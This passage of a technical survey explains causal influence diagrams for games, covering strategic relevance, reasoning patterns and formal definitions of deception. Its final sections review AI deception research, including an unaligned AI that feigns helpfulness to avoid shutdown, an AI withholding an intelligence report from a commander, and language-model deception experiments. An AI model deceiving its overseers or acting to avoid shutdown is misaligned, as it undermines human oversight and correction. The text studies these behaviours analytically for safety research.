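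Antos and Pfeffer nevertheless regard the smaller set of equilibria as a "significant refinement". Some of the lost equilibria are implausible. In the job market where neither player knows temperament, one Nash equilibrium has everyone going to university because the employer would reject anyone who didn't. University lowers applicants' utility by 1.5 on average and doesn't benefit the employer. If someone did stay away, carrying out the threat would give the employer less utility on average than hiring them. Deleting the link D1→D2 removes this equilibrium. Game theorists have other ways to exclude such threats, including subgame perfect equilibrium, which Hammond and colleagues extended to MAIDs in 2021.

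More information can therefore leave players worse off, which cannot happen to a single decision-maker. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *What You Earn from What You Learn* that remembering more can likewise hurt in a two-player game but never in a one-player problem.

The film star's favorite equilibrium depends on how the robot breaks a tie, though it involves no threat. If the robot slightly preferred one restaurant, it would always go there, and the star would learn nothing by following. If it instead slightly preferred good food, food would affect its utility, so edge removal would keep the link and the equilibrium would survive.

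Some theorists exclude these ties on principle. Pfeffer and Gal restrict players to well-distinguishing strategies, which respond only to differences that affect the player's own payoff. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* suggests that the equilibria left after edge removal are probably what economists call Markov perfect equilibria, in which players use only "payoff-relevant information". Without such an assumption, influence may still pass along a deleted link in some equilibria of the original game. With sufficient recall, the smaller game always has an equilibrium, so the original has at least one in which no influence passes along that link.

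### Keeping every equilibrium payoff

Milch and Koller suggested that a better test might be the question "Would anyone care if agent a ignored X at D?", but left the formal definition to future work. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) studies a closely related problem, in which players who remember everything base their choices on a shorter summary. It gives two conditions.

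A set of summaries is **mutually sufficient** if each player's summary is enough for that player whenever the others also use theirs. This is close to the idea behind edge addition, and it guarantees that the original game has at least one equilibrium in which everyone relies on the summaries, but other equilibria may be lost. For example, suppose Alice takes either 0 or 1 from Bob. Bob sees what she took and then gives her a bonus of 1 or a penalty of 1, neither of which affects his own payoff. If Bob ignores what she did, she takes 1. If he rewards her for taking 0 and penalizes her for taking 1, she takes 0, and he is better off. Bob can achieve this only by using information that is irrelevant to his remaining payoff.

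A summary is **unilaterally sufficient** if it is enough for a player whatever the others do, and if the player can learn nothing more from the discarded details about the others' strategies, their information or the state of the world. The player can then replace those details with real randomization, because they are no more useful than a private coin flip. Tang and colleagues prove that such summaries preserve every Nash equilibrium payoff.

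Under this stricter condition, the food-loving star's robot could not discard what it knows about the food, because the food is part of the state that determines the star's payoff. But the condition also prevents the simplification in the road-building game. The buildings to the north are other owners' choices, so ignoring them would mean discarding evidence about those owners' strategies. All those links would have to stay, and the rules would again grow exponentially with the length of the road.

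A summary that depends on the strategies in use might discard more. Such a summary commonly replaces the shared record of past moves with the beliefs that the record supports, but Tang and colleagues show that this can leave no equilibrium. In their counterexample, Alice makes one of two moves, one of which gives her a small bonus, and Bob then responds. In equilibrium, Bob holds the same belief about the hidden state after either move, but he has to respond differently to offset the bonus. He could not do this if his response could depend only on his belief. Finding a strategy-dependent summary that always preserves at least one equilibrium, or all of them, remains an open problem in their paper.

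## When one player's best rule depends on another's

If hard-working applicants go to university and lazy ones don't, an employer should hire the graduates. If only the lazy ones go, it should hire the applicants without degrees. The employer sees the same degree in both cases, so it needs to know the applicant's decision rule as well as the applicant's choice.

Koller and Milch call decision A **strategically relevant** to decision B, or say that B "relies on" A, if the agent at B has to consider the rule at A to find its own best rule. Formally, this means there are two sets of strategies that differ only in the rule at A, and some rule at B that is best against one set but not the other.

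The applicant relies on the employer too. Through hiring, a degree adds 5 × (g − n) to the applicant's expected payoff, where g and n are again the shares of graduates and non-graduates who get a job. A hard worker loses 1 by going to university, so should go if g − n is more than 1/5. A lazy applicant loses 2, so should go only if g − n is more than 2/5.

### A path test for relevance

Koller and Milch's test, which they call **s-reachability**, needs only the graph. To find out whether A is relevant to B:

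1. Add a new node, the dummy parent, with a single arrow pointing into A.
2. Treat B and everything the agent observes at B as known.
3. Look for an open path from the dummy to a utility node that belongs to B's agent and lies downstream of B.

If the search finds an open path, the graph allows A to be relevant to B.

Each value of the dummy stands for a different rule at A. An agent choosing at B compares the expected utility of its actions, given what it has observed. If no open path links the dummy to the agent's utility, switching the rule at A doesn't change these expected utilities, so the best action stays the same. Koller and Milch trace the dummy-parent device to work by Geiger and colleagues in 1990 on which probability tables affect the answer to a question about a Bayesian network.

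In the job market, the employer knows the applicant's education, D1, when it makes the hiring decision, D2. Observing D1 opens the path dummy→D1←T→U2 because D1 is a collider, so the applicant's rule is relevant to the employer. The test of whether the employer's rule is relevant to the applicant attaches the dummy to D2 and treats T and D1 as known. The path dummy→D2→U1 is open because the applicant does not know the hiring decision in advance, so the employer's rule is also relevant to the applicant.

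A player who sees a move may still need to know the rule behind it. This doesn't happen in chess, where nothing is hidden, but it does in a card game that Koller and Milch describe. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet before deciding whether to bet as well. What the second player can learn about the card from the bet depends on how the first player bets with good and bad cards. The game's graph has the same shape as the job market's, with the card in place of temperament.

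Relevance can also run in only one direction. In another of their examples, Alice wants an ocean view from a patio she may build, but a tree in Bob's yard would block it. She can secretly poison the tree. Bob sees whether it looks sick and decides whether to call a tree doctor. Alice then sees whether the doctor came and decides whether to build.

Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice was to poison the tree, because once he knows whether it is sick, the cause doesn't affect whether it will survive. Alice needs to know Bob's rule. It affects both whether poison would kill the tree and what she can infer from the doctor's visit, since a visit means little if Bob calls the doctor every year.

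The test is sound and complete in the sense used for the single-agent incentives. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the test also applies when one agent makes several decisions.

### The order of solution

A **relevance graph** contains only the decision nodes, with an arrow from A to B if A is relevant to B. (Koller and Milch drew the arrows the other way in 2001 and reversed them in 2003, so published diagrams differ.) If the graph has no cycles, an analyst can solve the game one decision at a time. In the tree game, the analyst first finds Bob's best rule for calling the doctor, then Alice's for building the patio, and then Alice's for poisoning the tree.

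The job market has arrows in both directions, so the analyst can't work out either player's rule first and has to find them together. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go to university, each player's probabilities come from the other player's payoffs. The employer hires all graduates and four-fifths of non-graduates because hard workers are willing to either go or not go only if the gap between the two hiring rates is exactly 1/5. Half of the hard workers go because exactly one in three non-graduates is then hard-working, and the employer is willing to either hire or reject non-graduates only at that share.

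If the employer sees temperament (T) as well as education, knowing T blocks the path dummy→D1←T→U2. No other path from the dummy to U2 is open, so the employer's best rule no longer depends on the applicant's. The analyst can start with the employer, whose best rule is to hire hard workers and reject lazy ones, whether or not they have a degree. Since a degree cannot help anyone get a job, no applicant goes to university.

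Large games often mix the two cases. A **strongly connected component** is a set of decisions in which the arrows lead from each decision to every other, directly or through others in the set. Koller and Milch's algorithm divides the relevance graph into the largest such components. Arrows between components never form a cycle, so the components can be put in order. The algorithm begins with a component that relies on no other, finds an equilibrium among its decisions, fixes those rules and moves to the next component. Decisions in later components can have any placeholder rule that gives every action a positive probability, because the current component does not rely on them.

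Their original road-building game, in which owners see only the two plots immediately to the north, shows the benefit. An owner relies on the owner across the road and the one to the south, neither of whom has built yet, but not on the two to the north, whose plots are already visible. Each pair of facing plots therefore forms a component, and the algorithm works along the road from south to north.

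With only four owners, a standard method that lists every combination of strategies would need a table with more than 10²⁷ entries. The component method solved a game with 34 owners in less than an hour and a half on 2001 computers. It saves no work when all the decisions rely on one another, as in the job market, because the whole game is then one component. The result is also guaranteed to be an equilibrium only if players don't forget, for the reason shown in the example of the forgetful film star.

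### Arrows between rules

A relevance graph leaves out the probabilities and payoffs, which also affect what rule an agent should choose. Hammond and colleagues include them in a **mechanised graph**, which keeps the original graph and gives each node one extra parent, a **mechanism variable**. This variable represents the decision rule for a decision node, and the table of probabilities or payoffs for a chance or utility node. Extra arrows from mechanism variables into decision rules show what each agent takes into account when choosing a rule.

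In the job market, the employer's rule has three such arrows pointing into it. They come from the mix of temperaments in the population, the employer's payoffs and the applicant's rule. The employer's rule in turn points into the applicant's, so the two rules form a cycle, although the original graph has none. (If a machine predicted choices by reading an agent's rule, the graph would need another arrow, from the rule to the prediction.)

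These arrows reveal influence that the original graph does not show. Suppose the government pays the employer 3 for every lazy worker it hires. The employer now gains by hiring anyone, so it hires everyone, and applicants have no reason to go to university. A payment to the employer has changed what applicants do. In the original graph, no directed path could carry this effect, because utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. In the mechanised graph, it runs

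employer's payoff table→employer's rule→applicant's rule→D1

Causal models usually assume that one variable's mechanism can change without changing the others. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games, because agents choose their rules in response to the other mechanisms.

The arrows that belong in the graph also depend on what counts as a best rule. Koller and Milch's test assumes that a rule must be best after every possible observation. A Nash equilibrium allows bad responses to observations that never occur, because they don't lower the player's expected utility. Anything that affects which observations occur can then affect which rules are best. For plain Nash equilibrium, Hammond and colleagues therefore add a second test for an open path from the mechanism variable to the agent's observations when no variables are conditioned on.

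The employer who sees both temperament and education passes the first test for independence but fails the second, because the applicant's rule determines who has a degree. Suppose this employer hires hard-working graduates and rejects everyone else, and all hard workers go to university. This is a Nash equilibrium. The employer never meets a hard worker without a degree, so its plan to reject one doesn't reduce its payoff. If some hard workers skipped university, the same plan would reduce its payoff by 4 for each of them, because it would lose 1 instead of gaining 3. Solving the game one decision at a time rules out this equilibrium, as subgame perfect equilibrium does.

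### Interventions before and after the rules are chosen

An outsider can intervene on the applicant's choice in two ways. One is to set D1 after both players have chosen their rules, which leaves the employer's rule unchanged. The other is to replace the applicant's rule, for example with "always go", before the employer chooses its own. This can change the employer's rule, because that rule is a descendant of the applicant's in the mechanised graph.

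The labels "before" and "after" refer to what the players know when they choose. An employer that has never heard of a ten-year-old law will act as if the law came after its choice.

The front-door calculation treated the employer's hiring rule as already chosen. If the employer keeps hiring 90% of graduates and 10% of others, sending everyone to university instead of no one raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.51 to 0.59.

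Now suppose the employer knows what the ministry has done. If everyone has a degree, the employer learns nothing from seeing one. Half of the applicants are hard-working, so a hired worker performs well with probability 0.60, as before. This is higher than the 0.50 from an unfilled post, so the employer hires everyone. If no one has a degree, the same calculation applies, and the employer again hires everyone.

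| | Everyone goes | No one goes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer keeps its old rule | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Employer knows and adapts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Before the ministry acted, posts turned out well 62.2% of the time, because degrees helped the employer avoid some of the lazy applicants. Both measures remove the information that degrees gave about applicants. An employer that adapts is indifferent between the two measures but would rather have neither.

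Which row of the table is correct depends on what the ministry wants to predict. The effect is 0.08 in a first hiring season when no employer has noticed the change, and zero once all of them have. If half the employers know, the average effect is 0.04. More records of past hires would not help the analyst choose between these figures, because the front-door formula takes its hiring rates from those records, and those rates describe the old rule. To predict the new rule, the analyst has to know what the employer wants and what it knows.

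Economists call this problem the **Lucas critique**, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one government policy may fail under another because people choose their behavior with the policy in mind. In the usual example, past records may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. But if a government raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms that expect it will build it into wages and prices, and unemployment may not fall.

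Lucas's followers responded by estimating what a policy leaves unchanged, such as preferences and technology, and then working out afresh how people would behave. In a mechanised graph, this means keeping the probability and payoff tables and solving again for the decision rules. The analyst has to make an assumption about how people choose, and the answer can be wrong if people adapt slowly or badly. For example, if an employer never reviews its hiring rule, the old records give a better forecast than solving for a new rule.

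### When only some players know

Often some players know about a change and others don't. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) gives the example of a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one firm depends on how the other firms adapt and which of them know about it.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They build every intervention from four basic operations: changing how a variable is determined, changing a mechanism variable, adding a variable, and removing one. Each player sees only some of these operations. For instance, a worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed.

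To work out the result, an analyst orders the operations so that, at some point, the game matches a given player's view of it. The analyst solves the game at that point, fixes the player's rule, and then applies the remaining operations. Sometimes the sequence has to undo an earlier operation, for example when a player believes in a change that never took place. The two kinds of intervention that Hammond and colleagues describe are the extreme cases, in which a player sees all of the operations or none.

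This framework also covers commitment, in which one player fixes a rule and reveals it before the others choose. Suppose the employer in the original job market commits to hiring every graduate and 61% of everyone else. A degree then adds 5 × 0.39 = 1.95 to an applicant's expected payoff, which is enough to persuade hard workers to get one, but not lazy workers. The employer averages 0.89 per applicant, more than the 0.5 it gets in each of the game's three kinds of equilibrium.

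The commitment has to be binding, because once only hard workers go to university, everyone without a degree is lazy and the employer would prefer to reject them all. It also has to be public. If applicants don't know about it and still follow the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university, the employer rejects 39% of an average group of applicants and earns 0.11.

A reward can backfire when only one player knows about it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Mishra and colleagues use, two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Normally both defect, for a total of four years. Suppose a reward lets both go free if they both cooperate, but only Alice knows this. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium in the game she sees, alongside mutual defection. If she is equally likely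 to choose either action while Bob still defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years. The example is fragile because Alice never does better by cooperating than by defecting, even with the reward, so a slight preference for safety would bring her back to defection.

Mishra and colleagues also look for the smallest set of variables that an outsider would have to control to make one player's best rule independent of another's. In the job market, controlling education alone is enough. Setting it from outside removes its links to temperament and the applicant's rule, so the employer no longer has any reason to consider that rule. Hiding education from the employer would work too. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance graphs to study a similar problem in groups of learning programs, where a designer tries to steer the group by intervening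 on one member before the strategies form.

### Causal questions with several answers

A causal question about a game may have more than one correct answer, even when it is clear who knows what, because the game may have more than one equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer as a set, with a value for each equilibrium that fits the question.

In the job market's three kinds of equilibrium, applicants get an average payoff of 5 if nobody goes to university, 4 if half of the hard workers go, and 3.5 if everyone goes. Someone who meets a graduate can rule out the first kind and conclude that graduates average either 4 or 3.5.

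Forcing an applicant to go without the employer's knowledge is harder to evaluate. In the two kinds of equilibrium where some people go to university, the employer hires every graduate, and a randomly chosen applicant who is forced to go can expect 3.5. Where nobody goes, the employer never meets a graduate, so its rule may hire any share q of them. The applicant can then expect 5q − 1.5, which may be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range.)

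Telling the employer about a lottery before it chooses a rule can make the lottery's effect easier to predict. Suppose the lottery sends half of all applicants to university. Since a degree no longer reveals anything about temperament, the employer's only best rule is to hire everyone. This gives a single prediction for applicants' average utility, 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

When several answers remain, an analyst can give the highest and lowest, assign probabilities to the equilibria, or look for a conclusion that holds in all of them. For example, if everyone were hard-working, every applicant would get a job in every equilibrium. In the original game, only 85% of applicants get a job when half of the hard workers go to university, and all applicants get one in the other two kinds of equilibrium. Making everyone hard-working therefore doesn't lower an applicant's chance of a job, whichever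 equilibrium the players are in.

Excluding empty threats would not narrow the range for the forced applicant. It makes sense for an employer to reject an unexpected graduate if it thinks only a lazy person would do something so unusual, and to hire one if it thinks the opposite. Records from a market without graduates cannot show which the employer believes, so the analyst would have to ask the employer or send it a graduate and see whether it hires them.

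## Four ways a decision can matter in a game

A player who gains nothing by choosing one action over another has no reason to think about the choice. Pfeffer and Gal identified the paths a game's graph must contain for a player to have a reason, and sorted them into four patterns.

A decision is **motivated** if the agent sometimes has a reason to prefer one action to another. Hold the other players' rules fixed, and write EU(d | q) for the agent's expected utility from action d after observation q. The decision is motivated if, for at least one observation q and two actions d and d′,

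EU(d | q) ≠ EU(d′ | q)

In the equilibrium where half of the hard-working applicants go to university, the applicant's decision is motivated only because lazy applicants do better by not going. Hard-working applicants do equally well either way, so if all applicants were hard-working and the employer kept the same rule, the decision would not be motivated.

Antos and Pfeffer call a decision **effective** if at least one of the four patterns is present, which can be checked from the graph alone. The graph contains no numbers, so it can't show that a decision is motivated. But every motivated decision is effective when players respond only to differences that affect their own payoffs.

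### The paths behind each pattern

Suppose Ann makes a decision, A, and Ben later makes a decision, B. Their payoffs are UA and UB.

Ann's decision has a **direct effect** if a directed path runs from A to UA without passing through another decision. The simplest such path is a single arrow, A→UA, but the path may also pass through chance nodes.

In the other patterns, Ann cares about her choice because of what Ben will do. A directed path has to run from A to B with no decision in between, so that Ben can respond to her choice. Another directed path has to run from B to UA, so that his response matters to her. Ben also needs a reason to respond, which he has only if something connects A to his own payoff, and the kind of connection determines the pattern.

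In **manipulation**, Ann's choice affects Ben's payoff along a directed path that avoids B. The smallest graph is

A→B, A→UB, B→UA, B→UB

Suppose an employer can see applicants' temperament and rejects lazy ones. A government scheme then offers the employer 3 for hiring anyone who has registered with it, and registering is free. Hiring a lazy applicant normally costs the employer 2, but if the applicant has registered, the employer gains 1. A lazy applicant can therefore get the job by registering. Registration affects the applicant's payoff only through the employer's decision.

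In **signaling**, Ann's choice and Ben's payoff are connected by a back-door path, usually because they share a cause, C. The smallest graph is

C→A, C→UA, C→UB, A→B, B→UA, B→UB

The back-door path must be open given what Ben observes apart from A and its consequences. If Ben already knew C, he would learn nothing about it from Ann. Ann also needs a reason to let her choice depend on C, so a second path must connect C to UA without going through A.

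The card game from the section on ignored observations has a third player, a messenger, who lacks this second path. The messenger sees the card and tells the guesser what it is, truthfully or not. The messenger gets $10 if the guess is "high", $5 if it is "medium" and $2 if it is "low", whatever the card is. The messenger therefore has no reason to describe a high card differently from a low one, so the guesser has no reason to listen.

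In **revealing-denying**, an indirect front-door path connects Ann's choice to Ben's payoff. The smallest graph is

A→R, C→R, C→UB, R→B, B→UA, B→UB

The placement agency example from the section on front-door paths fits this graph. A is the agency's choice of test accuracy, C is an applicant's temperament, and R is the test result. The path A→R←C→UB is open to Ben because he observes the collider, R.

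| Pattern | Path that identifies it | Known variables when testing the path |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | From A to UA, directed, through no other decision | None |
| Manipulation | From A to UB, directed, not through B | None |
| Signaling | From A to UB, back-door, through C | What Ben observes, apart from A and its consequences |
| | From C to UA, not through A | What Ann observes, apart from C and its consequences |
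| Revealing-denying | From A to UB, indirect front-door | What Ben observes, including the collider |

Any other decision along these paths must also be effective, so Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm initially treats every decision as effective and repeats the four tests each time it rules one out.

The pseudocode they published in 2008 for these tests needs two corrections. For revealing-denying, it leaves A's descendants out of the variables that Ben knows. The first collider on an indirect front-door path always descends from A, so a literal implementation treats the path as blocked and never finds the pattern. For signaling, the pseudocode starts the back-door search at C instead of A, so it would miss any C that has no causes in the graph, such as temperament. Hammond and colleagues later included the four patterns in their open-source software for analyzing MAIDs.

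### Why an applicant might go to university

In the job market, the applicant's decision passes two of the four tests. It has a direct effect through D1→U1. It can also signal temperament, because D1←T→U2 is open when the employer observes only education, and T→U1 connects temperament to the applicant's own payoff.

Manipulation is impossible because the only directed path to the employer's payoff goes through the hiring decision. Revealing-denying is absent too, because every indirect front-door path to U2 has its collider at the applicant's payoff, which the employer doesn't observe. The employer's decision has only a direct effect, since nobody chooses after it.

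Small changes to the graph give the applicant different reasons:

| Change to the job market | Direct effect | Manipulation | Signaling | Revealing-denying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | yes | no | yes | no |
| The applicant doesn't know T | yes | no | no | no |
| University costs everyone the same | yes | no | no | no |
| The employer also sees T | yes | no | no | no |
| University teaches skills the employer values | yes | yes | yes | no |
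| The applicant doesn't know T, but the employer sees graduates' exam results, which depend on T | yes | no | no | yes |

If applicants don't know their own temperament, there is no arrow T→D1, and their choice can't signal it. The cost of university is then their only reason to care about the choice.

The exam in the last row gives these applicants another reason to skip university. Suppose hard-working graduates always pass and lazy ones always fail. An applicant who skips university gets the job, for a payoff of 5, because the employer would rather hire an unknown applicant than reject one. An applicant who attends has an even chance of being hard-working and getting the job, and loses 1.5 on average by attending, so the expected payoff is 5/2 − 1.5 = 1. Skipping university keeps the employer from learning whether the applicant is hard-working, which the applicant doesn't know either.

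If university costs everyone the same, the arrow T→U1 disappears, and temperament gives the applicant no reason to choose differently. Fox describes the job market as a variation on the economist Michael Spence's Job Market Signaling game, in which a degree is informative because its cost differs between applicants. The path test can show that the costs differ, but not which group has the higher cost. If university cost hard workers 2 and lazy applicants 1, the graph would be the same and would still pass the signaling test. But any hiring rule that made a degree worthwhile for hard workers would also make it worthwhile for every lazy applicant, so graduates would not be more likely to be hard-working than other applicants in any equilibrium.

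Antos and Pfeffer state, as a lemma, that deleting arrows from a graph never creates a new pattern. The job market example shows that this is not true of every deletion. When the employer sees temperament, T blocks D1←T→U2, and the applicant cannot signal. Deleting the arrow T→D2 lets the applicant signal again. Their algorithm would not delete this arrow, because an employer who sees temperament has a use for it.

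### A worker with a reputation

In Antos and Pfeffer's most elaborate example, a principal wants an agent to do a task in each of two rounds. The agent is either good or bad, but the principal can't see which. In each round the principal offers a price, and the agent then chooses high or low effort. Good agents prefer high effort and bad agents prefer low effort, but the price also affects their choice.

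After the first round, the principal sees whether the agent did the task adequately or poorly. The agent's reputation, which can be high, medium or low, changes accordingly, and a medium reputation is the most likely to change. The principal considers the new reputation when making the second offer.

The algorithm can list every pattern in a game instead of stopping at the first one for each decision. Antos and Pfeffer supplied the interpretations themselves:

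| Decision | Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Direct effect | Offers and effort affect the payoff of the player who chooses them |
| Each offer | Manipulation of the agent | A higher price makes high effort more attractive |
| First effort | Manipulation of the second offer | A bad agent works hard to seem good, then exploits the reputation |
| First effort | Signaling the agent's type | A good agent works hard so that the principal will offer more |
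| First offer | Signaling the current reputation | The price shows the agent how the principal regards it |
| First offer | Revealing or denying the agent's type | A well-chosen price shows which kind of agent it is |

An agent with a low reputation may think its reputation is beyond repair and not work hard, while one with a high reputation has less need to protect it. An agent with a medium reputation has the most to gain from effort, so the principal would like to signal to that agent that its reputation is medium.

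The last pattern follows the path first offer→first effort←type→principal's later payoff. The collider is the agent's effort, which the principal learns about from the finished task. Here the same player reveals the information and uses it. Suppose high effort costs a good agent 1 and a bad agent 2, and the agent thinks only about the current round. A bonus of 1.5 for high effort persuades good agents but not bad ones, so the principal finds out which kind it has hired. A bonus of 2.5 persuades both kinds, so the principal gets good work but doesn't learn the agent's type.

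The claim that the agent manipulates the second offer is less convincing. First-round effort meets the path condition because the principal benefits from a task done well, so effort affects the principal's payoff without going through the second offer. But if each round has its own payoff, that benefit is already settled when the principal makes the second offer, and gives the principal no reason to offer more. A bad agent who pretends to be good is changing what the principal believes, which is closer to signaling. The test would be more accurate if it included only payoffs that the other player can still change.

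The patterns also don't show how much any of these reasons matters, but they can still help someone play the game. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Helps Humans Solve Complex Games*, Antos and Pfeffer turned the patterns into advice for people playing a repeated principal-agent game. People who received the advice did better than those who did not.

*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the four patterns to games in which players may disagree about what game they are playing. In the paper's example, an intelligence agency knows that either none or exactly two of its members are working against it. Members collect information, summarize it and pass it to their superiors. An analyst who wants to know whom to suspect can look for members whose position allows manipulation, signaling or revealing-denying, without knowing anyone's exact payoffs. The patterns also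 show which report such a member would have a reason to falsify. Identifying people with an opportunity and a possible motive is some help in deciding whom to watch, but it is not evidence that they have done anything.

### What economists mean by these words

Spence's kind of signaling fits Pfeffer and Gal's pattern well, but economists also use "signal" for information that no player sends. In *The Structure of Signals* (2012), a signal is the private information on which a player bases a decision. In that sense, the applicant's temperament is a signal to the applicant, and a test result is a signal to the employer.

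"Manipulation" is further from ordinary usage, where it suggests something underhand. Pfeffer and Gal's pattern covers any case where one player changes what another stands to gain, including an open offer of more money, which most economists would call an incentive.

Other researchers use "manipulation" to mean influence through information. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player who judges each move by the worst outcome that could follow. A second player can change the first player's choice by revealing information that rules out some of those outcomes. In one small game, the second player gets 2 by keeping quiet and 3 by revealing the information. Revealing it works only if it makes the worst outcome of one move better than the worst outcome of the other. In Pfeffer and Gal's terms, this is closer to revealing-denying than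 to manipulation.

None of the four patterns requires anyone to say anything false. The same graph can describe both a hard worker who gets a degree to impress an employer and a bad agent who works hard to seem good.

### When influence counts as deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception by comparing a game with a version in which the other player knows more. They call the two players a signaller and a target. At an equilibrium, the signaller has

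- an **incentive to influence** a variable if, under some worse policy for the signaller, the variable would have behaved differently however the others best responded;
- an **incentive to signal** V if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision, but would have none if the target observed V;
- an **incentive to deceive** the target about V if, in addition, the target acts differently from how it would act after observing V.

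The definition doesn't refer to beliefs or intentions, which people may dispute when the signaller is a machine. It is also very broad. For example, the job market has an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the employer hires everyone. If only lazy applicants went, which would be a bad policy for them, the employer would reject graduates and hire everyone else, so applicants have an incentive to influence hiring. They would have no such incentive if the employer saw temperament, because it would then hire exactly the hard workers. Since it actually hires everyone, the definition implies that applicants have an incentive to deceive it about their temperament, even though none of them goes to university.

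Ward and colleagues accept this breadth on purpose. They want to include lies of omission, and they argue that a demanding standard suits applications where safety is critical. They define a truthful policy as one that leads the target to act as if it had observed V. If the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, they prove that no other policy is better for the target. In the job market, a policy of going to university only if hard-working would raise the employer's average payoff from 0.5 to 1.5. (Going only if lazy would be equally truthful by this definition, because the employer could infer just as much.)

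The graph for their main example has the same seven arrows as the one for the job market. An AI system is either aligned with human preferences or not, with equal probability, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help, and a human sees this choice and decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 by acting according to its type and loses 1 by acting against it, but gains 10 by staying on and loses 10 if shut down. In the equilibrium they study, the human would shut down any system that didn't help, so both types help and both stay on. An unaligned system gives up its preferred action to avoid being shut down, just as a lazy applicant might go to university to get a job.

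The definition and the four patterns give different results when deception is a side effect. In another of their examples, an AI system can either report whether a diamond is in a vault or give an extremely precise prediction that the human operator can't understand. The system is rewarded only for precision, so its decision has a direct effect on its payoff. But the decision can't be a signal in Pfeffer and Gal's sense, because no path leads from the human's decision to the system's payoff. Ward and colleagues still find an incentive to deceive, because the precise prediction leaves the human uninformed.

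They also count some revealing-denying as deception. In their third example, an AI system decides whether a human commander receives an intelligence report about a possible nuclear attack. The system hasn't seen the report and always prefers that the commander not launch. The commander wants to launch only if an attack is coming. Without the report, the commander would launch only if an attack were more likely than not, so the system passes on the report in that case and withholds it when an attack is less likely. Withholding it counts as deception even though the system doesn't know what the report contains. Ward and colleagues note that this case would not count as deception if the definition were based on honesty (conveying what the agent believes) instead of truthfulness (conveying the facts).

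### Adding belief and intention

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli developed a narrower definition, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarize and test. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the signaller does not believe it.

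Belief and intention are both defined through behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose some other policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues use a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for its preferred action, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. In equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. By defending, it deceives the attacker, who acts as if the defender were strong. A strong defender also defends, but it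 does not deceive the attacker, because the attacker's belief is true.

This definition no longer counts applicants who all stay at home as deceivers. Staying at home saves money compared with going only if hard-working, whether or not the employer's decision is at stake, so the employer's decision isn't why they stay. But in the equilibrium where everyone goes, lazy applicants do deceive the employer, because they pay 2 for a degree they wouldn't get if they were sure of the job.

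The definition's weak point is its account of belief. In that equilibrium, the employer knows that half of all graduates are lazy but hires them anyway because hiring is the better bet. It acts as it would if it knew that each graduate was hard-working, so the definition attributes that belief to it. Most people would say the employer has taken a calculated risk and has no false belief. The attacker in the war game is in the same position, but its odds are better.

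Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first uses the path-specific objectives described earlier to remove, during training, the path from the signaller's decision to the target's decision. In the war game, the signaller learned the honest policy. But teaching, persuasion and coordination also depend on that path, as do manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying.

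A second game shows the drawback of removing the path. The target bets on a number that only the signaller can see, and the signaller's reward depends entirely on the bet. The signaller usually wants the bet to be correct, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Without the path, the signaller could not affect its own reward and learned nothing.

The other method, called shielding, keeps the path but checks each candidate policy for deception in every possible situation and rejects the policy if it finds any. This produced the best honest policy in both games. Shielding must start from a policy already known to be safe, and checking every situation may be impossible in a realistic environment. The experiments also kept the target's policy fixed, so they don't show what happens when the target adapts.

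### Deception in games with language models

Several later papers apply similar ideas to artificial agents. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws on the study of animal signaling and defines deception as inducing false beliefs to obtain a benefit. The benefit requirement would exclude the system with the diamond, which gains nothing from the operator's confusion. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has language-model agents play *Among Us*, a hidden-role game, and treats deception as an action that changes other players' beliefs and votes.

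In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues add misinformation to causal graphs as a separate kind of action. It changes what another agent sees when it investigates a variable, but not the variable itself. In the party game Mafia, claiming to be the detective doesn't make a player the detective, but it may change how others vote. The observation has two causes, the truth and the lie, so it is a collider, as in revealing-denying. If the liar knows the truth and chooses the lie accordingly, there is a back-door path as well, and the lie can also be a signal. Fritzen and colleagues propose a way for an agent to plan around such lies, but they have not tested it, and the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the game.

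An experimenter can test for the dependence on the target's knowledge by changing what the target knows. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran similar experiments on two families of language models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. In some cases, the models' behavior looked deceptive but the proposed deceptive mechanism was absent. In others, the recipient's information affected whether a model preferred a deceptive answer. Shkolnikov adds that even this would not show that the deception was the model's own doing, since the model's objective or strategy may have come from elsewhere.

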